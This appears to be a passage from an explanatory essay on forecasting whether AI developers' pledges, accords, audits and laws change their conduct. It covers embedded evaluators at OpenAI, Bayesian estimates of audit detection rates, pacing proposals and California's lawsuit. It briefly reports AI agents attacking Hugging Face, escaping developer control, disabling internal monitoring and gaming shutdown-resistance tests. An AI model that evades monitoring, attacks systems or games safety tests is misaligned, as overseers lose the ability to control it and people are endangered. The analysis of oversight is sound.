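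Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests that the information is correct. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Apollo gave no start date, so its four months will end in mid-March 2027 at the earliest.

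The other agreements are less clear. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. Goodfire will publish some of its findings but will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks much like contract work, though he is glad of the extra help. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down a possible sale to OpenAI for more than $5 billion. METR has a rule against compensation, but neither NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) nor Mother Jones reports what OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire, which anyone relying on their evaluations would need to know.

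OpenAI describes the access as deep. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors will get some of the same resources as its researchers, and so may find failures it had not anticipated. OpenAI linked the programme to its promise of independent assessments under the White House accord. In reply to critics, it told NPR that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

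Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo still considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent assessment, including access to records that would help if a developer tried to hide bad news. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety organisation, says a model may do well on a test of whether it resists shutdown because its developer trained it for that test, and only the training data would reveal this.

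The critics mostly accept that the four assessors are credible but object to the terms they work under. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Korbak wrote that Altman's pledge had been "an awkward overpromise" which OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that in many cases OpenAI approves both the members of the assessment teams and the staff they meet.

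Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but fall short of what Altman promised. That seems right, because an employee who needed permission to talk to most colleagues and couldn't read their messages would not have normal employee access. Since OpenAI calls this a first phase, the fairest score for Altman's pledge at the end of November is "not yet kept". This is weak evidence about what type of developer OpenAI is, because a narrow pilot could be a cooperative company's first step or all that a selective one will offer.

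Anthropic's arrangement with METR is probably closer to AAL-2 than any of OpenAI's four arrangements, because it covers the company's practices and incidents as well as particular models. Neither company's arrangements could rule out deliberate deception, because the evaluators depend on the developer for most of their evidence and cannot independently confirm that it is complete.

### How much a clean report should reassure

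Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.2 chance that a developer has a serious problem. An assessor then reports finding none. If *d* is the probability that the assessor detects and reports a problem that exists, and assessors never report one that doesn't, Bayes' rule gives:

P(problem | clean report) = 0.2(1 − *d*) / (0.2(1 − *d*) + 0.8)

| Detection rate *d* | Chance of a serious problem after a clean report |
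|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 |

A clean report cuts the estimated chance of a serious problem to a quarter of what it was if the detection rate is 0.8, but only to about two thirds if the rate is 0.4. Two equally honest and skilled assessors could have these different rates just because one had more access.

A developer's control over publication can do as much damage as poor access. Suppose an assessor detects 80 per cent of serious problems, but the developer blocks half of the adverse findings. Out of 100 serious problems, readers hear of 40. A clean published report then leaves a 0.13 chance of a serious problem, the same as if the assessor had detected only 40 per cent and published every finding. Apollo's agreement forbids redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but an unfavourable finding may also be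 confidential.

A narrow scope has the same effect. If half of the possible serious problems lie outside what the assessor can examine, a detection rate of 0.8 within the scope is again 0.4 overall. The losses multiply, so an assessor who can examine half of the possible problems, finds 80 per cent of those, and can publish half of the findings has an overall rate of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. A clean report then lowers the estimated chance of a serious problem only from 0.20 to 0.17.

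Assessors can limit the damage from blocked findings if they can tell readers that something is missing. Suppose every blocked finding leaves a visible redaction, and 30 per cent of reports with no adverse finding also contain a harmless one. When a report has no published adverse finding, the chance of a serious problem is 0.05 if it also has no redaction, the same as if no findings were blocked. If it has a redaction, the chance is 0.28, which is higher than before the assessment. But if developers redact something harmless in 95 per cent of reports with no adverse finding, a redaction is hardly informative, and the chance after seeing one is 0.13. The right to point out redactions therefore helps readers most when developers redact sparingly. The same applies to refused attestations.

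The developer's record also affects how much an assessor is likely to see. Suppose the detection rate is 0.8 at a cooperative developer, 0.4 at a selective one and 0.1 at an adversarial one. With the forecaster's original weights, the average rate is 0.61 and a clean report leaves a 0.09 chance of a serious problem. With her weights after the broken pledge, the average falls to 0.40 and the chance of a serious problem after a clean report rises to 0.13. That chance would be higher still if she thought adversarial developers were more likely to have a serious problem in the first place.

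A second assessor helps only if it can find problems the first one missed. If two assessors each have a detection rate of 0.4 and their misses are independent, two clean reports leave a 0.08 chance of a problem. If both miss the same problems, perhaps because neither can read internal messages, the chance stays at 0.13, as it was after one clean report. OpenAI's four assessors are mostly looking for different things, so a clean report from Goodfire would do little to rule out the gaps Transluce is looking for.

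All these detection rates are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. A developer could help estimate them by planting known flaws in its models and records without telling the assessors where they are. If the assessors found eight out of ten, the best estimate would be 0.8, though with so few flaws the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.97. Someone other than the developer should choose the flaws, because a developer that wanted its clean reports to look convincing would plant ones that are easy to find.

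## Forecasting what pledges, accords and laws will achieve

Embedded assessors get inside a company because of a pledge, an agreement or a law, and any of these can fail in three ways. Nobody may adopt the rule, the developer may not follow it, or the developer may follow it without much changing. A forecaster can estimate adoption, compliance and effect separately and multiply them:

expected reduction in risk = P(adopted) × P(followed | adopted) × reduction if followed

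The reduction is relative to what the developer would have done without the rule. The formula assumes that a rule nobody follows achieves nothing.

Suppose a state is considering a bill that would require an independent safety test before each major release. The forecaster in the running example wants to know how much the bill would reduce the yearly chance of a serious accident at her developer. That developer is big enough to influence the vote.

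| Type | P(adopted) | P(followed, if adopted) | Reduction if followed | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.6 | 0.95 | 50% | 28.5% |
| Selective | 0.4 | 0.7 | 30% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial | 0.3 | 0.4 | 10% | 1.2% |

The reduction differs even among developers that follow the bill. A cooperative developer shows the testers everything relevant. A selective one submits the models it releases but keeps its riskiest ones for internal use, which the bill doesn't cover. An adversarial one tells the testers as little as the bill allows.

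With the forecaster's original weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected reduction is 20 per cent. With her weights after the broken pledge, it is 11 per cent. Averaging each column before multiplying would give 0.51 × 0.82 × 0.40, or 17 per cent, with the original weights, which is too low because the same developer tends to score high on all three columns. If the bill passes, her original forecast should rise from 20 to about 39 per cent.

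### What a developer can do about a proposed rule

A developer can support a rule, try to reshape it, oppose it, comply with it narrowly or leave the jurisdiction. Support and opposition mainly affect adoption. In July 2025, for example, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for AI models, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign the code.

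When a developer reshapes a bill, the effect is easier to misread. Suppose the selective developer in the table persuades legislators to weaken the bill. The bill's chance of adoption rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and the developer's chance of complying rises from 0.7 to 0.9, but the reduction in risk from compliance falls from 30 to 10 per cent. The expected reduction therefore falls from 8.4 to 6.3 per cent, even though newspapers could truthfully report that the developer now supported regulation and that the bill was likely to pass.

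OpenAI and Anthropic both supported federal regulation in 2026, but a forecaster should expect very different effects from their plans. OpenAI's blueprint, published in June, proposed that a government centre evaluate leading models before release. But as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. A yearly outside audit would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework, but not whether its public reports were complete. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

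When developers comply narrowly with a law, adoption and compliance stay high but the law has less effect. According to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi takes this as proof that the company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". A more charitable explanation is that a company facing penalties has good reason to put in a legal document only what it is sure it can do. Either way, measuring the law's effect by the company's most ambitious policy would overestimate it.

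AI developers usually threaten to leave a jurisdiction before they plan to do it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Moving away from the investors and staff concentrated there would be expensive, so the threat isn't very credible. But the AI boom also helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, so legislators may not want to test the threat.

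### The calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps. Leading companies would admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they advance, and finally governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic only to admitting evaluators. The limits on speed depended on other companies, and he wrote that some of the necessary coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

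Altman agreed with the call for pacing and also promised evaluators. Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that his reply did not endorse any specific policy. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

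Musk's version of pacing would have a very different effect from Amodei's. It would slow releases while widening the gap between what a developer's internal models and its released models can do. Unreleased models can also do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on a model that OpenAI had not released. So the executives adopted the term "pacing" in September without adopting a limit that a forecaster could check them against.

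Governments were less willing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Chinese suspicion is not surprising, because Amodei had tied pacing to keeping ahead of China and, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, supports restrictions on chip exports. This suspicion makes the international step less likely, but agreement among American companies doesn't depend on that step.

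### Which actions cost the companies something

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026), the company moved the start from November to January 2027 to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others.

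Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic has a three-month lead, the delay could use up half of it. Amodei also said no security incident had prompted the decision. If that is right, the delay is better evidence of cooperation, because after an incident even a selective developer might have had to wait.

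There are also reasons to doubt that the delay cost so much. Small-scale research continued, and only Anthropic knows whether it would otherwise have been ready to start in November. It released two models that month, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading only 11 days earlier, rose 5 per cent on the day of the essay. Investors apparently didn't expect a large loss, although they may also have been reacting to the essay's news that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

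It is harder to estimate how much OpenAI gave up through its restraint. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but released a successor within weeks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay may not have left it short of money.

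| Action | Likely cost to the company | Evidence that would make it more convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a slower pace | Almost none | A numerical limit that the company accepts |
| Postponing pretraining | Up to six weeks of its lead | Evaluators confirm the original plan and the actual start |
| Waiting 14 days to use a new model for capability research | Two weeks of faster research for each such model | Records of how staff used the model |
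| Moving staff to safety work | The capability work they would have done | The same people still do safety work a year later |
| Postponing a stock market listing | Later access to public investors | The company states which safety conditions it is waiting for |

### Why a developer may want binding rules

A developer might support a law because it would like to be more careful but would fall behind its competitors if it did so alone. It might want a good reputation with customers, recruits and politicians. Or it might expect the law to burden its rivals more than itself. These motives can coexist, but they predict support for different provisions.

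| Provision | Wants relief from competition | Wants a good reputation | Wants to burden rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speed limit for all leading developers | Supports it, with enforcement | Praises the aim but avoids details | Supports it only if it preserves the company's lead |
| An exemption for small developers | Accepts it if they are far behind | Accepts it | Opposes it |
| Legal liability even for companies that obey the rules | Accepts it if rivals face it too | Avoids the subject | Opposes it if large companies have most to lose |

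*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. A government agency or an approved third party would test models and audit companies, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release. Companies would also have to admit embedded evaluators, wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and meet safety standards that rise with capability. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that obeyed the federal law could still be liable for harm caused by carelessness.

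These details are fairly consistent with Anthropic wanting relief from competition. The legal waiting period is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic is trying on its own, which makes sense if the company wants more restraint than it can sustain alone. The wait could also hurt the leader most. If a rival is three months behind and the law covers only models that advance the frontier, a 90-day wait could erase most of the leader's advantage. But if the law also covers the rival's next model, both companies wait and the leader may stay ahead.

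Reputation also matters. When recruits tell Amodei they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi suspects that some candidates may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false impression of its importance. A safeguard is no less useful because a developer adopted it to attract staff, but forecasters should expect the developer to lose interest in it if recruits stop caring.

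A company's spending and the amendments its lobbyists request are better evidence of the policy it wants than an essay is. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is evidence that Anthropic wants regulation, but it doesn't show which kind. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is weaker evidence about OpenAI's policy than a corporate one would be.

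### Do pacing and regulation protect the leaders?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei is asking to set the pace while running the company in the lead, and that the company was preparing to sell its shares to the public. If all developers slowed down equally, the leading company would keep its lead, and Amodei himself wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

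Regulation could also make it harder for new companies to enter the market. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" for a startup that reaches the frontier. If they cost $20 million for each new model, for example, they would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $2 billion model but 20 per cent to the cost of a $100 million one.

Supporters of regulation can reply that a law need not impose these costs on small companies. It can apply only above a high threshold, and the government can run or pay for the tests. A startup that trains a model as dangerous as the leading developers' models should arguably face the same tests, but not necessarily pay the same fee. Khan notes that OpenAI promises in its blueprint to protect startups but doesn't say where the threshold would be or who would pay.

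A rule can reduce danger even if its supporters profit from it. In the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fewer competitors can mean more spending on safety, though the model does not cover high prices or the political power of the remaining companies. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely entirely on self-regulation by large technology companies, and Karpf also thinks that competition pushes companies towards carelessness and that regulation can change this. The dispute is therefore mostly over who writes the rules. The objection about supporters' motives applies more to private agreements among the leading companies than to a law with public hearings and a regulator that can say no to them.

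### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page document has four layers:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
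- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An external auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or single testing method. The Accord also sets no limit on the speed of development, so the labs in Gan's model race just as hard under it as they would without it.

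The companies agreed to deadlines two months later. After meeting with the government on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then. None of these deadlines had passed in early December, so nobody could yet judge the companies on whether they met them.

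Adoption is therefore settled for the six signatories, and they seem likely to meet the dates because doing so takes little effort. The effect is much less certain.

If a company has a 0.9 chance of hiring an auditor, the auditor has a 0.4 chance of finding a given serious problem, and the company then has a 0.7 chance of fixing it, the chance that the audit leads to a fix is only about 0.25. Some of these fixes would have happened without the Accord, since Altman had promised outside assessors 17 days before the signing. The Accord may add more at Nvidia, Meta or xAI if they would otherwise have admitted fewer outsiders.

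An accord can also make a law more or less likely. Amodei called the Accord "a start", whereas David Sacks welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Suppose the Accord reduces risk by 5 percentage points, and a law would reduce it by 30. If legislators decide the Accord is enough, and the chance of a law falls from 40% to 20%, the expected reduction from a law falls by 6 points, slightly more than the 5 gained from the Accord. If the Accord gives legislators a text to build on, it could reduce risk by far more than 5 points. Both outcomes are still possible, because the Accord mentions future laws and the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

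### State laws and a federal replacement

In its June blueprint, OpenAI cited California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as evidence of a growing consensus. It proposed that Congress adopt the three laws' common requirements and then stop states from regulating the same risks (preemption). SB 53 is already in force. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

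Khan's main worry is that the state laws would end before the federal system is ready. Congress could cancel them in a day, but the federal centre would need years to develop its tests, and nobody agrees yet on how to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself. Suppose state laws prevent one serious accident a year across the industry, and a federal system would prevent two but takes two years to start. Over three years, the state laws would prevent three accidents and the federal system two. The federal system would catch up only after four years. Someone who expects the most dangerous period to come sooner than that should be wary of giving up the state laws, even if the federal law is better.

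OpenAI could therefore support the three state laws and still want to replace them. A question only about whether a company "supports SB 315" would not reveal this. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, which would avoid the gap.

Some critics think all these plans are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. If developers followed it, the ban could have a much larger effect than a waiting period. But it is presumably less likely to pass, and compliance would be hard to check if a company could develop the technology in secret.

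### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also use laws it already has. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety. He is suing under the state's unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers the community. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

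No court has ruled on the allegations. The laws have already been adopted, so a forecast depends on what the court finds and what it orders. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation. He says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. If each incident were one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted a misleading promise to each of a million users as a separate violation, the total would be $2.5 billion.

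Other remedies could matter more than the fine. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he describes. An order to install better monitoring could reduce risk even if the fine were small.

The case is also evidence of how OpenAI treats official requests for information. Bonta's complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. If the court agrees, this would count against the company more than refusing to endorse a new law, because answering a subpoena is a legal duty. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will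 continue to.

A lawsuit may also make developers less open. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own publications, including its report that agents had disabled monitoring inside the company. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings could get them sued. A drop in reported incidents in 2027 would therefore not necessarily mean that fewer incidents occurred.

### Writing a question that resolves on conduct

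Forecasting questions tend to resolve on announcements because announcements are easy to check. A question about conduct needs to name the developer, an observable action, a deadline and a source that the developer doesn't control.

| Resolves on an announcement | Resolves on conduct |
|---|---|
| Will OpenAI hire an auditor under the Accord by 31 December 2026? | By 30 June 2027, will that auditor publish findings on at least one unreleased OpenAI model and state what access it had? |
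| Will Anthropic say that it has delayed its next model? | By 31 March 2027, will an embedded evaluator confirm that pretraining started no earlier than January and that Anthropic met its written security goals first? |
| Will Congress pass a law on frontier AI in 2027? | In the second half of 2028, will a federal agency test every new model from the six signatories before its release? |

The last question is about tests rather than blocked releases because an agency that never blocks a model may be weak or may have deterred every violation.

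The question's author should also say how it will be resolved if nobody can tell what happened. If missing evidence counts as "no", the forecast doesn't separate misconduct from secrecy. If the question is left unresolved, a developer can keep its worst conduct out of the record by staying silent. It is better to allow three answers, "yes", "no" and "not confirmed", and ask for a probability for each. The question should also avoid repeating a pledge's vague verbs. A company that "will aim" to hold a board meeting has kept its word even if the meeting never happens, so the question should ask whether the committee met and received the auditor's report.

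The effect of a pledge, accord or law needs its own forecasting question, with a measure that better inspection won't distort. Developers could report more incidents because safety got worse or because assessors started finding more. The number of incidents that victims discover in their own systems is a better measure because it depends less on what the developer chooses to look for or admit.
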